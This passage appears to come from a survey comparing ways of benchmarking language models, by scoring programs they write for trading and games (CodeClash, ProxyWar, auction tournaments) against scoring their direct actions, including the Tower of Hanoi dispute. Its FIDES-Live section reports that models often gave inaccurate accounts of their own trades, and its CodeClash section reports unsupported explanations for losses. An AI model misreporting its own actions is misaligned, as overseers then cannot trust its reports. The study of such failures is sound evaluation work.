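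Cao and colleagues also had language models review the submissions. The reviewers' scores averaged 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.1 for automatic analysis, which the researchers take as a sign that reviewers overlook reliability problems. This is weak evidence, because the reviewers mainly scored faithfulness to the strategy and risk control, while the automatic analysis scored reliability and robustness. The *MintEval* results support the same conclusion much better.

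The most dependable check is to compare the program with a trusted one. *Market-Bench* (Srivastava et al., 2025) does this, comparing positions over time as well as profits. A client who asks a model to write a program has no trusted one to compare it with, but they can still write down a few situations in which they know what the strategy should do, and test the program on those.

### Descriptions, code and results

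A model that writes a trading program usually also describes it and may predict how it will perform. The code, the description and the prediction can be inconsistent with one another. For example, the model might say the program "limits losses to 5%" when the code does something else and the backtest shows a loss of 12%.

*FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's earlier protocol, FIDES, which checked 40 generated strategies for such gaps by comparing them with their descriptions and backtests. It scored whether the description matched the code, whether the implementation was sound and whether the claims matched the results. Tian and colleagues keep these scores separate from returns because a strategy can do well on all three and still lose money.

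An auditor can distinguish two kinds of error by comparing the client's request, the model's description of the program, and the code. If the description matches the request but not the code, the model has made a programming error. If the description matches the code but not the request, the model has misinterpreted the request. An auditor who has only the backtest can't distinguish either error from a sound strategy that performed badly that year.

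### Auditing actions without a program

Direct action can leave a detailed record too. When a model trades, for example, testers can save its full input, its answer, the resulting trades and the state of the account. In *FIDES-Live*, Tian and colleagues audited such records from ten models that traded with simulated money in September and October 2026. Most of the data came from cryptocurrency trading, with a smaller test on US stocks. After each round, the model also had to report what had happened.

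In all 7,609 rounds, the cash and holdings matched the recorded trades. The models' reports were less reliable, with 90.8% of those on cryptocurrencies accurate. DeepSeek V3.2 gave valid trading decisions 98.7% of the time but accurate reports only 14.3% of the time. In one report, it correctly stated that it had placed no orders but gave the number of completed orders as two. Many of the failed reports, across all models, were in the wrong format, so not all of them are evidence of confusion about money.

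The models could also make promises, for example to keep a certain share of the account in cash. They kept 94.4% of their promises on cryptocurrencies, but only 62.6% of those they made together with an order. The records suggest that the lower rate came from a safety check rather than from a tendency to break promises when trading. The check blocked some of the orders, which left the account unchanged and made many promises impossible to keep. The models kept 37 of 131 promises in rounds with blocked orders and 139 of 150, or 93%, in rounds where the orders went through. An audit of recorded actions can therefore correct a misleading total without access to any code.

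Records can also be used to test skill directly when the best action is known. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their card games exactly and compared 66,306 decisions with perfect play. GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal action in 99.1% of its decisions. This shows that it plays these games extremely well, even if we don't know what rule it follows.

Such records can't provide the rule itself. Tian and colleagues' checks don't cover whether a model's reasons matched its orders, or what it would have done at a different price. Testers can explore the second question by replaying a saved prompt with one number changed, and the answer is repeatable if the model runs on a deterministic server. But each replay covers only one case. Testers would need a million prompts to try every combination of ten values for each of six indicators, and they couldn't continue once the company withdrew the model.

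Anyone can download an open model, run it on a deterministic server on cases that never occurred, and get the same answers as everyone else, so it is a fixed rule in the same sense as a program. But no one can predict what the model will do by reading its billions of weights, whereas the readers in *GENSTRAT* could predict what short programs would do by reading them. Programs can lose this advantage as they grow. In CodeClash, where models keep rewriting their own code, the repositories become messier from round to round.

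## Whether tournaments between programs separate models

Games test generated programs more cleanly than markets do, because any given year of prices happens only once, whereas two game programs can play each other thousands of times, with a winner each time. Several research groups have ranked models this way, and their rankings separate strong models from weak ones. However, the results depend much more on the choice of game and on how well a single draft of a program happens to turn out than on luck in individual matches.

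### How matches become ratings

A rating summarises many wins and losses in one number per player. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each player *i* a strength *s* and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Software finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely, and usually converts them to the Elo scale that chess players use:

$$R_i = 1200 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\, s_i.$$

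A player 100 points ahead should win 64% of matches, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. The 1200 is a convention, so a rating of 1400 in one tournament is not comparable to a rating of 1400 in another.

Ratings also depend on which other programs play. Suppose program A beats program B in 60% of their matches. If no other program plays, A's rating is 70 points higher. Then program C joins, and every pair plays equally often. A beats C 60% of the time, but B beats C 90% of the time. B's rating is now about 25 points higher than A's because B is better at beating a weak program, although A still wins most of its matches against B.

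Testing every program against one fixed opponent avoids this problem, but that opponent may not separate weak programs from competent ones. In *OptiArena* (2026), twelve models tried to improve programs for several games. One score compares each improved program's results against a fixed opponent with those of a weak program and a competent one. In Othello and Hex, the weak and competent programs did about equally well against that opponent, so the score could not measure progress from one to the other.

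### Eight models in six games

The largest of these tournaments is *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), in which eight models wrote programs for six games, called arenas. The games are BattleSnake, the snake game that *RevengeBench* also used; Core War, in which small programs try to crash one another in a shared memory; Halite, a contest for territory; RoboCode, a tank battle; RobotRumble, a fight between teams of robots; and no-limit poker.

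Two models compete for 15 rounds, each with two phases. In the edit phase, each model gets up to 30 turns to read files, run commands and change its program. In the competition phase, the two programs usually play 1,000 matches, and the program that does better wins the round. Each model then receives the match records, but not its opponent's code. It keeps no information from earlier rounds except what it has saved in its own files.

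Every pair of models played ten tournaments in every arena, for a total of

$$\binom{8}{2} \times 6 \times 10 = 1{,}680 \text{ tournaments, or } 25{,}200 \text{ rounds}.$$

The ratings count tournaments won. This is better than counting rounds, because a model that wins one round usually wins most of the others in that tournament, so 15 rounds contain much less information than 15 independent contests.

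| Model | Overall | BattleSnake | Core War | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 ± 18 | 1470 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 | 1361 | 1423 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 ± 17 | 1339 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 | 1409 | 1293 |
| o3 | 1343 ± 17 | 1357 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 | 1338 | 1309 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 ± 16 | 1253 | 1339 | 1111 | 1233 | 1033 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1200 ± 16 | 1369 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 | 1217 | 1092 |
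| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 ± 16 | 1115 | 1043 | 1186 | 978 | 1315 | 1044 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 ± 18 | 833 | 1170 | 824 | 886 | 1033 | 1016 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 ± 20 | 860 | 929 | 784 | 945 | 890 | 1057 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 29 points ahead of GPT-5, but that difference has a standard error of about 25, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The gap between third and fourth place is 120 points, which is too large to be luck. If the errors are independent, 23 of the 28 pairs of models differ by more than two standard errors. Yang and colleagues also recalculated the ratings many times from resampled tournaments. Any two models kept the same order about 98% of the time, and Claude stayed first in 84% to 90% of the samples, depending on the method.

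These errors describe how much the results would vary if someone repeated the tournaments in the same six games. They don't account for the choice of games, which matters a lot for ranking the top models. Claude is 442 points ahead of GPT-5 in Core War and 351 points behind it in poker. GPT-5 Mini is second in BattleSnake and poker but last in Core War. If the six games were a random sample of all the games Yang and colleagues could have used, Claude's average lead of 32 points over GPT-5 would have a standard error of about 110, and its average lead of 514 points over Qwen3 Coder would have a standard error of about 66. A different set of games would probably still separate the best models from the worst, but it could easily change the winner.

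*From Code to Play* (2024), an earlier study in which language models searched for good game programs by repeatedly revising them, reported that results depended more on the task than on model size. This finding fits the results among the top models in CodeClash, but not the gap between the top and bottom models.

The number of opponents made less difference to the ranking. Yang and colleagues ran 20 more Core War tournaments in which six models competed at once. The order was the same as in the two-player version, except that GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast, which had been close, swapped places. But individual rounds were much less predictable. The winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% when two models played.

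### First programs and later improvements

A CodeClash rating combines two abilities, writing a good program and improving it over 15 rounds. *CATArena* (2025) scores the first program and the improvement separately. Its agents also compete in repeated tournaments, and they revise their code by studying their own results and learning from other agents. The two scores are "not strictly correlated", so a model that starts well won't necessarily improve the most. Similarly, in *QuantCode-Bench*, letting models repair their trading programs changed their ranking.

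Yang and colleagues argue that models adapt badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds, but less than a third of the rounds right after a loss. After five losses in a row, it won less than 15%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a round that follows a loss is more likely to come from a tournament the model is losing. A model that won every round of 71% of its tournaments and lost every round of the rest would never win after a loss, even if both sides were improving at the same speed.

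The records of what the models did are better evidence. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review them, and in a sample of cases its labels agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 88% to 94% of the time. In almost 80% of rounds, nothing that o3 had looked at justified the changes it made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth. In BattleSnake, Claude gave an unsupported explanation for a loss in 46% of rounds.

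Models also kept creating files without tidying up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 per tournament and never used 18 of them after the round in which it made them. One of its BattleSnake folders contained 13 scripts whose names began with "analyze_", most of which did the same thing. This makes the code harder to audit, but it apparently caused Claude few losses. o3 created fewer than five files per tournament and finished close behind Claude. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between win rates and editing habits such as how many files or lines a model changed.

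Access to the opponent's code didn't help much either. In an extra experiment with three models in one arena, Claude looked at its opponent's code in 99.3% of rounds and won slightly fewer rounds than it had without access. GPT-5 looked in 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 percentage points. Strong models gained much more from reading programs in *GENSTRAT*, but those programs were short and came with a description.

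### The luck of a single draft

Even if a program plays many matches, the next program the same model writes may be much better or worse. An auction tournament shows how large this difference can be.

*Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025) compared 40 programs written by language models with 17 written by humans. Each program ran a delivery company with two vehicles. In every match, 50 delivery jobs were auctioned one at a time, and the company that asked for the lowest payment got the job. The companies then planned their routes, and the one with the larger profit won. A good program has to estimate how much each new job will add to its costs, which depends on the jobs it already has and those it may win later.

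Four models each wrote ten of the 57 programs, two for each of five ways of prompting. In each tournament, every program played every other program twice, swapping companies for the second match, so a program could win at most 112 matches. The 12 tournaments, on four road maps, had 57 × 56 × 12 = 38,304 matches in total.

| Model | Average wins of its ten programs | Best program | Worst program |
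|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 75.5 | 95.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.2 | 68.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37.1 | 67.9 | 23.3 |
| DeepThink R1 | 34.8 | 79.4 | 5.7 |

Each program performed consistently across tournaments, with a standard deviation usually below 5 wins. But two programs by the same model, prompted in the same way, could perform very differently. One prompting method had GPT-5 criticise and then revise its program. One of the two resulting programs finished 12th with 83.5 wins, and the other finished 47th with 25. DeepThink R1's two programs from another prompt won 79.4 and 13.3 matches.

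Across the 20 pairs of programs written by the same model with the same prompt, the standard deviation between programs was about 22 wins. That gives a standard error of about 7 for the average of ten programs and about 10 for the difference between two models' averages. These standard errors are approximate because some of the programs were revisions of others. GPT-5's lead of 34 wins over Gemini is clear, but the tournament doesn't separate the other three models. With one program per model, even GPT-5 could have come last.

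This variation is far greater than in *AlphaForgeBench*, where programs for the same query had similar scores. The trading queries often specified most of the strategy, while the auction programs had to solve a hard planning problem and anticipate a competitor. A small mistake in a complicated program can make it lose most of its matches. CodeClash handles this variation better than the auction tournament, because each model developed 70 separate programs for every arena, ten against each opponent.

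### Tournaments and ordinary coding tests

Tournaments might be worth the effort if they revealed differences that simpler tests miss. In *ProxyWar*, Peng, Wang and Wu (2026) had 18 models write programs for nine games, from Sudoku and mazes to Connect Four and poker. The programs were first tested, for example on whether they made legal moves, and the models could revise their programs up to three times. The programs then competed. Peng and colleagues ran this process five times with new programs, and rated them with TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games.

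The paper reports a correlation of only 0.23 between each model's test score before any repairs and its tournament rank, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. It concludes that ordinary tests do not predict how well programs perform in competition.

*ProxyWar*'s own results for the individual models suggest a closer relationship between test scores and tournament results. Test scores have a correlation of about 0.6 with a model's average rank over the nine games, and about 0.45 with its share of matches won. o3-mini had the best test score, 97.3%, and won the second-highest share of matches, 38.8%, although Peng and colleagues give it as an example of a model that did best on the tests but had only a middling tournament result. DeepSeek-R1 is a much better example of a mismatch, since it was 15th on the tests but won the highest share of matches, 39.6%. The tests were *ProxyWar*'s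 own, so the correlation doesn't show how well a standard coding benchmark would predict the tournament results.

Tournaments did detect some differences that a test of correctness would miss. For Sudoku, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a short program that tries numbers and backtracks when it gets stuck. GPT-4.1 wrote a more sophisticated search that should have needed fewer attempts, but the extra bookkeeping made it nearly 28 times slower. Over the five rounds, DeepSeek-R1's average rank in Sudoku was 1.4 and GPT-4.1's was 14.8.

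Each model played over 10,000 matches, but wrote only five programs per game. If all 18 models were equally good and their ranks were random, a model's average rank over five rounds would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{18^2-1}{12}} \Big/ \sqrt{5} \approx 2.3.$$

The actual standard deviation was 2.8 in tic-tac-toe, hardly more than chance would produce, and 3.6 in Reversi. The tic-tac-toe result makes sense because the game is so simple that two good programs always draw. Across all nine games, the standard deviation was 2.3, compared with about 0.8 expected by chance. *ProxyWar* therefore separates the models well when it combines many games, but much less well in a single easy game.

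The winner still depends on how one combines results across games. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average rank, 5.2, but won only 31.2% of its matches, a lower share than six other models did. Reporting both measures and the results for each game would be more informative than naming one best model.

### Programs by human experts

In November 2025, CodeClash attracted attention because Claude Sonnet 4.5, its highest-rated model, didn't win a single round against a program written by a human expert. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still states that top models "lose every round against expert human programmers".

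In their revised paper, Yang and colleagues ran a broader test. They collected 58 human programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and ranked them by having them all play one another. Each model started against the weakest program and moved up after each win. None of the four models in the main results reached the top of either ranking. Claude's best ranks were 43 in RobotRumble and 205 in Core War, GPT-5's were 51 and 201, and GPT-5 Mini's were 57 and 260.

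The ranks make more sense if rank 1 is the strongest program. In that case, Claude beat 16 of the 58 RobotRumble programs and 60 of the 264 Core War programs, while GPT-5 Mini beat only 2 and 5. Yang and colleagues instead describe GPT-5 Mini's ranks as the best, which would mean that it beat all but one of the RobotRumble programs. That is hard to reconcile with the "substantial gap" they describe between models and experts, or with GPT-5 Mini's last place in Core War in the main tournament. On either reading, the models beat some human programs, so the claim that they lose every round applies only to stronger human programs.

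Humans also did better in the auction tournament. Students had written the top five programs in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and 33 of the 40 programs by models finished below a simple baseline that always bids the same estimated average cost. When Danassis asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the winning program, the new version came tenth, winning 89.7 matches per tournament compared with the original's 108.2. However, the students had two to three weeks to write their programs. Danassis also picked those programs mainly because they had done well in earlier contests, so they don't represent the average student's work.

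All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The results therefore probably underestimate how well current models would do against the same human programs.

### Direct play separates models too

Ratings for newer models are available from direct play. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reports results from Game Arena, where 39 models chose their own moves in games such as chess, checkers and four in a row. In chess, where the lowest-rated model is set to zero, these were some of the highest ratings:

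| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 1608 to 1687 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 1422 to 1496 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 1400 to 1467 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 1275 to 1352 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1235 | 1193 to 1268 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly first, while the next two models are too close to separate. The intervals correspond to standard errors of about 20 points, similar to those in CodeClash, so direct play can produce precise rankings when there are enough games. The ratings span 1,648 points in chess and only 437 in CodeClash. This doesn't make chess the better test, because Game Arena has many more models, and a few very weak ones are enough to widen the range.

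Programs are clearly cheaper to evaluate. Gemini 4 Carbon used about 16 cents' worth of computing per turn. At that rate, a 40-move chess game would cost about $6.40 for one player, and 1,000 games about $6,400. In CodeClash, a model could spend at most one dollar on editing its program before each round, and the 1,000 matches that followed needed no further calls to the model. But researchers still have to pay for several programs per model to reduce the effect of luck in writing them.

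None of this shows that programs separate models better than direct play. CodeClash, *ProxyWar* and the auction tournament have no direct-play condition, and the Game Arena ratings come from direct play alone. In *GENSTRAT*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote programs and played against programs itself, but comparing two ways of ranking models requires many models that do both. Research on Code World Models, in which a model writes a game simulator for a search algorithm, also includes direct play, but its main question is which method plays better.

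A fair comparison would have the same models play the same games both by writing programs and by choosing actions directly, at the same total cost and with several new programs per model. For each method, researchers could then divide the standard deviation of the models' ratings by the typical standard error of a rating. In CodeClash, the standard deviation of the eight overall ratings is 164 and the typical standard error is 17, a ratio of almost 10. The ratio for direct play would have to come from the same eight models, because adding one very weak model would raise the ratio without making the test better.

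## Whether writing a strategy measures the same ability as carrying one out

A test can separate models reliably and still separate them by the wrong ability. Programmers who write strong chess programs often lose to them, and many strong chess players can't program. If language models are similar, a score for writing strategies can't replace a score for carrying them out. The objection rests on three premises:

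- A code score depends on how well the model programs, which established strategies it knows, and how well it foresees the situations its program will meet.
- An action score depends on how well the model keeps track of its situation, interprets new information and changes course.
- A model can be good at one set of skills and bad at the other.

If all three premises are true, a score on one test is not evidence of the ability the other test measures until someone shows that the two are correlated. The first two premises are fairly safe, although the skills overlap, since both tests require a model to understand the task and recognise a good decision. The argument depends on the third, which is an empirical claim.

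Zhang and colleagues concede that the two abilities differ but consider writing strategies the better one to measure. They think a model asked for a trade only picks the most reasonable label for today's market, without weighing long-term returns against costs. This is a good reason for a fund that wants help with research to use their benchmark, but it doesn't justify giving up on tests of trading.

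Of the six models that took both tests, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the most profitable strategies but lost heavily in some runs of the bitcoin experiment, while GPT-5.2, near the bottom for strategies, lost much less. This fits the third premise, but differences in risk-taking could also explain it. Gemini's strategies were the most volatile of the six, and taking more risk earns more on assets that rise over five years but loses more in a bad year.

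A better check would have many models take both tests on the same assets and compare the scores. Noise would weaken the correlation even if the abilities were identical. Let *R* be a test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. Then, if the noise in the two tests is independent,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{code}} \, R_{\text{action}}}.$$

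If code scores had a reliability of 0.9 and action scores had a reliability of 0.3, their correlation would be only 0.52 even if both measured the same ability. A low correlation between trading scores would therefore be weak evidence that the abilities differ. Puzzles provide clearer evidence because researchers can check every move.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

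*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, by asking them to list all the moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Each model answered 25 times for each number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and with a few more their accuracy fell to about zero. They failed at about the same point even when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle.

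Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test confused reasoning with typing. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves and would take about 330,000 tokens, while the models had a limit of 64,000. Lawsen instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admits to having run too few trials for strong statistical evidence. Lawsen's models wrote in the language Lua, but in Python the program could look like this:

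```python
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)     # clear the smaller disks away
    print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)     # put them back on top
```

The program is equally long for three disks and for thirty.

The token limit can explain failures with 13 or more disks, but a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop, citing an answer in which a model wrote that it would cut the list short. But stopping early would leave an incomplete list, not the wrong moves these models made. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language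 Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models and found no truncated answers.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks. When two copies of it took turns and discussed the puzzle, they struggled from four disks onwards, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

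A small, constant risk of a slip doesn't explain the pattern either. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, it solves the puzzle with probability

$$p^{\,2^n-1}.$$

With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50. If it made one error every 50 moves, the probability *p* of a correct move would be 0.98, and it would solve only 53% of five-disk puzzles. In fact, it was nearly perfect with five disks. Each move was therefore apparently harder when there were more disks, perhaps because models don't work through every position in the larger puzzles. Commenters on Lawsen's reply had noticed that models skip directly to the final list of moves.

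The list of moves measured how accurately a model could execute a long procedure without tools, while the program measured whether it could produce a famous algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a correct program would reveal little about understanding. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam.

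A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence of reasoning. A long list of moves isn't much better evidence, because each move is mechanical for anyone who knows the rule. Neither format tested whether a model could solve an unfamiliar problem.

The dispute also covered River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left together. Shojaee and colleagues originally included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, but later dropped them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across without writing any code, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled with just five pairs when the boat held three, because few sequences of moves work. A longer solution is therefore not always harder for a model to produce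 in text.

### Having the program and being able to follow it

The gap persists in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed that level, although it was by far the best at Boolean satisfiability, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. So even the ability to carry out long procedures seems to vary by procedure.

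*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) avoided famous algorithms by having models reconstruct randomly generated logical formulas. Given the terms found so far and 32 input-output examples, the model had to identify the next term. It first had to work out how the known terms affected each example and cancel their effect. With 255 known terms and 32 examples, this took up to 8,160 small calculations. A random guess had a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

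Two strong models from 2026, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, did the task with and without a tool for running code:

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Another four of Sol's attempts with code at 255 terms ended in server errors. Even if they count as failures, Sol was right 88% of the time with code and 1% without.

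A further experiment separated writing code from running it. Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen models solve one step by running code, then switched off the tool and presented the next step. The correct program and its output stayed in the prompt, but the models couldn't carry out the program by hand. Their accuracy never exceeded 0.4%, even with three chances to revise their answers.

This is strong evidence for the third premise, because the same model succeeds or fails depending on whether it does the executing itself. But the experiment tests exact calculation, which a real trading agent could usually do by running code. It doesn't show whether a model that writes good strategies is bad at interpreting news or responding to an opponent.

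Researchers who study how language models reason about other people's beliefs have found a similar gap between knowing and doing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless prompted, or it may represent the relevant facts without connecting them to its choice of action. Any of the three could produce a low action score. Testers can check the second explanation by asking the model about the relevant facts just before it acts and seeing whether its choices improve.

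The results also suggest that code helps most, compared with reasoning in text, when a task involves a lot of exact, repetitive work and someone can state the procedure in advance. With 15 known terms, Sol did equally well without code. Nobody knows how to write down a procedure for tasks such as judging whether a negotiator is bluffing, so a program that calls no model is little help with them.

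### Playing a game and programming its rules

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro both play games and write code for them. They gave it the written rules of a game and records of five complete games. In one condition the model chose every move itself. In the other it wrote a code world model, a Python program that simulates the game by listing the legal moves and calculating what happens after each one. Gemini corrected the program until it reproduced the recorded games or the budget ran out.

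Before each move, a search algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search used this program to simulate 1,000 possible continuations, then picked the move with the best results. The algorithm has long been standard in game-playing software and contains no language model.

Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini play ten games directly and also write each game's rules as a program, which a search algorithm used to choose moves. They had invented four of the games so that Gemini couldn't have learned them in training. The generated rules combined with search matched or beat Gemini's direct play in nine of the ten games. This doesn't show that Gemini is better at programming a strategy than at playing, because Gemini wrote the rules and the search chose the moves.

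As a control, Lehrach and colleagues also ran the search algorithm with the true rules of each game instead of Gemini's version of them. In the five games without hidden information, neither version gave clearly better results. Gemini therefore contributed an almost faultless translation of the rules into code, and the search algorithm supplied the skill at choosing moves. Any other model that translated the rules correctly would have got about the same score, even if it knew nothing about strategy.

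Gemini could contribute some strategic knowledge by writing a function that estimates how good a position is, so that the search doesn't have to play every game to the end. This improved the results considerably for one of the two players in a bargaining game, but made no noticeable difference in most of the other games.

A win for the program can be weak evidence of its quality. In gin rummy, a card game with complicated scoring, the program still predicted only about three-quarters of the test moves correctly after 500 calls to the model. It beat Gemini's direct play anyway, because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move in time. In Hand of war, one of the invented games, the program predicted 98% of the test moves correctly, but this was the only game in which it did worse than direct play. A test of this kind should report both accuracy on the rules and success in the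 game, because they are separate measurements.

### Code that checks or replaces the model's moves

Illegal moves can distort a test of direct play. In an online chess competition, they accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had Flash write code to prevent them. They describe three ways of dividing the work:

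- the code lists legal moves and the model ranks them;
- the model proposes a move and the code checks it, asking again if it is illegal;
- the code chooses the move and the model takes no part in the game.

Lou and colleagues mostly studied the second ability, carrying out a strategy. The language model Flash wrote and improved a program for each of 145 text-based games to check whether moves were legal, and all the moves in new test games were legal. They left out nine games that depend on free conversation, such as Mafia, in which players try to identify the liars among them.

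Across 16 two-player games, Flash with its checker won 56% of matches against Pro and lost 38%. But Pro played without a checker, so some of Flash's wins may have come from Pro's illegal moves. Giving both models the same checker would be a better test of which one plays better.

The 16 one-player games allow a more detailed comparison. These are the average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Player | Average reward |
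|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing its own moves | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a checker | 0.745 |
| Program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing its own moves | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning | 0.635 |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 0.844 |

The checker raised Flash's score by 0.07. Flash still chose the moves, so this gain came from removing illegal ones. Replacing Flash with its own program added another 0.125. Some of this second gain may come from practice, so it isn't clear evidence that Flash knew better strategies than it used when playing. Flash revised the program about 89 times on average and received information about errors and rewards after each round of practice. The models that played directly had no such practice. Researchers could separate the benefit of code from that of practice by letting a model play the same number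 of practice games and write notes for itself in plain English.

The program's lead over GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning in average reward is also small. GPT-5.2 did better in five games, the program in three, and they tied in eight. GPT-5.2 played each game only five times because of the cost. Testing both versions of GPT-5.2 cost about $640, whereas running the finished program cost almost nothing. The average reward therefore supports using the program for these games, but it doesn't show that Flash is a better player than GPT-5.2.

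Lou and colleagues didn't try to replace the model with a program in two-player games, because a good program would have to reason about the opponent and might also need to simulate the game.

Testers can measure what each part of a hybrid, such as a model with a move checker, contributes by changing one part at a time. They can test the model with and without the checker, then replace the model with a player that picks random legal moves. If the random player does almost as well, the game is a poor test of the model's judgement. A checker can also make an action score more valid, because without one, a model that understands chess strategy but sometimes breaks the rules can look like a model that understands nothing.

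### News, opponents and programs that change

The objection is strongest when a task depends on news that the program's author couldn't foresee. A program that sells a carmaker's shares whenever a headline contains "recall" would sell after "Regulator orders recall" and also after "Regulator drops recall demand". A model that reads each headline can tell them apart. The programs in *AlphaForgeBench* receive only prices, volumes and indicators, so their scores don't measure this ability.

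Profit is a poor measure of how well a model responds to news, because the price may already reflect the news by the time the model trades. Testers could instead show the model two versions of the same day that differ only in the headline, and check whether its decision changes in the right direction. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models consistently favoured their own internal simulations over signals from their surroundings. The headline test would also detect this weakness. The score of a program written in one attempt can't reveal it, because the model receives no such signals while writing.

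An opponent who changes style is a less clear-cut case, because a fixed program can adapt if its author planned for it. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 100 times and then switches to paper for good. A program that counts all the opponent's past moves and plays whatever beats the most common one will keep playing paper, which only draws, for 101 rounds before it switches to scissors. A program that counts only the last ten moves will switch after six. Both programs are fixed, but the second one's author foresaw that opponents might change. The code score therefore measures foresight about opponents, while direct play measures whether a model notices a change when it happens. These two abilities may lead to similar results in a long match against a familiar kind of opponent. Against someone who uses a trick the author never considered, only a player that can work out a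 new response has a good chance.

A program could also handle news by calling a language model to classify each headline and then trading according to a fixed rule. An auditor can still see what the program does after each classification, but not why the model classified a headline as good or bad news. The program can also behave differently from run to run unless the called model runs on a deterministic server. And if a weak model writes a program that calls a strong one, much of the score may reflect the strong model's ability. Evaluators who allow such calls should therefore have every program call the same model, and report how the score changes when they use a different one.

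The distinction between writing a strategy and carrying one out is even less clear for agents that rewrite their own code while acting. Suppose a task has *T* steps and the agent writes a new program every *k* steps. If *k* equals *T*, the agent writes one program, as in ordinary code-generation evaluation with one attempt. If *k* is 1, the agent can write a program at each step that contains only the instruction "buy", which is equivalent to choosing the action directly. The models in the CodeClash tournaments, which edit their programs between rounds, fall between these two cases.

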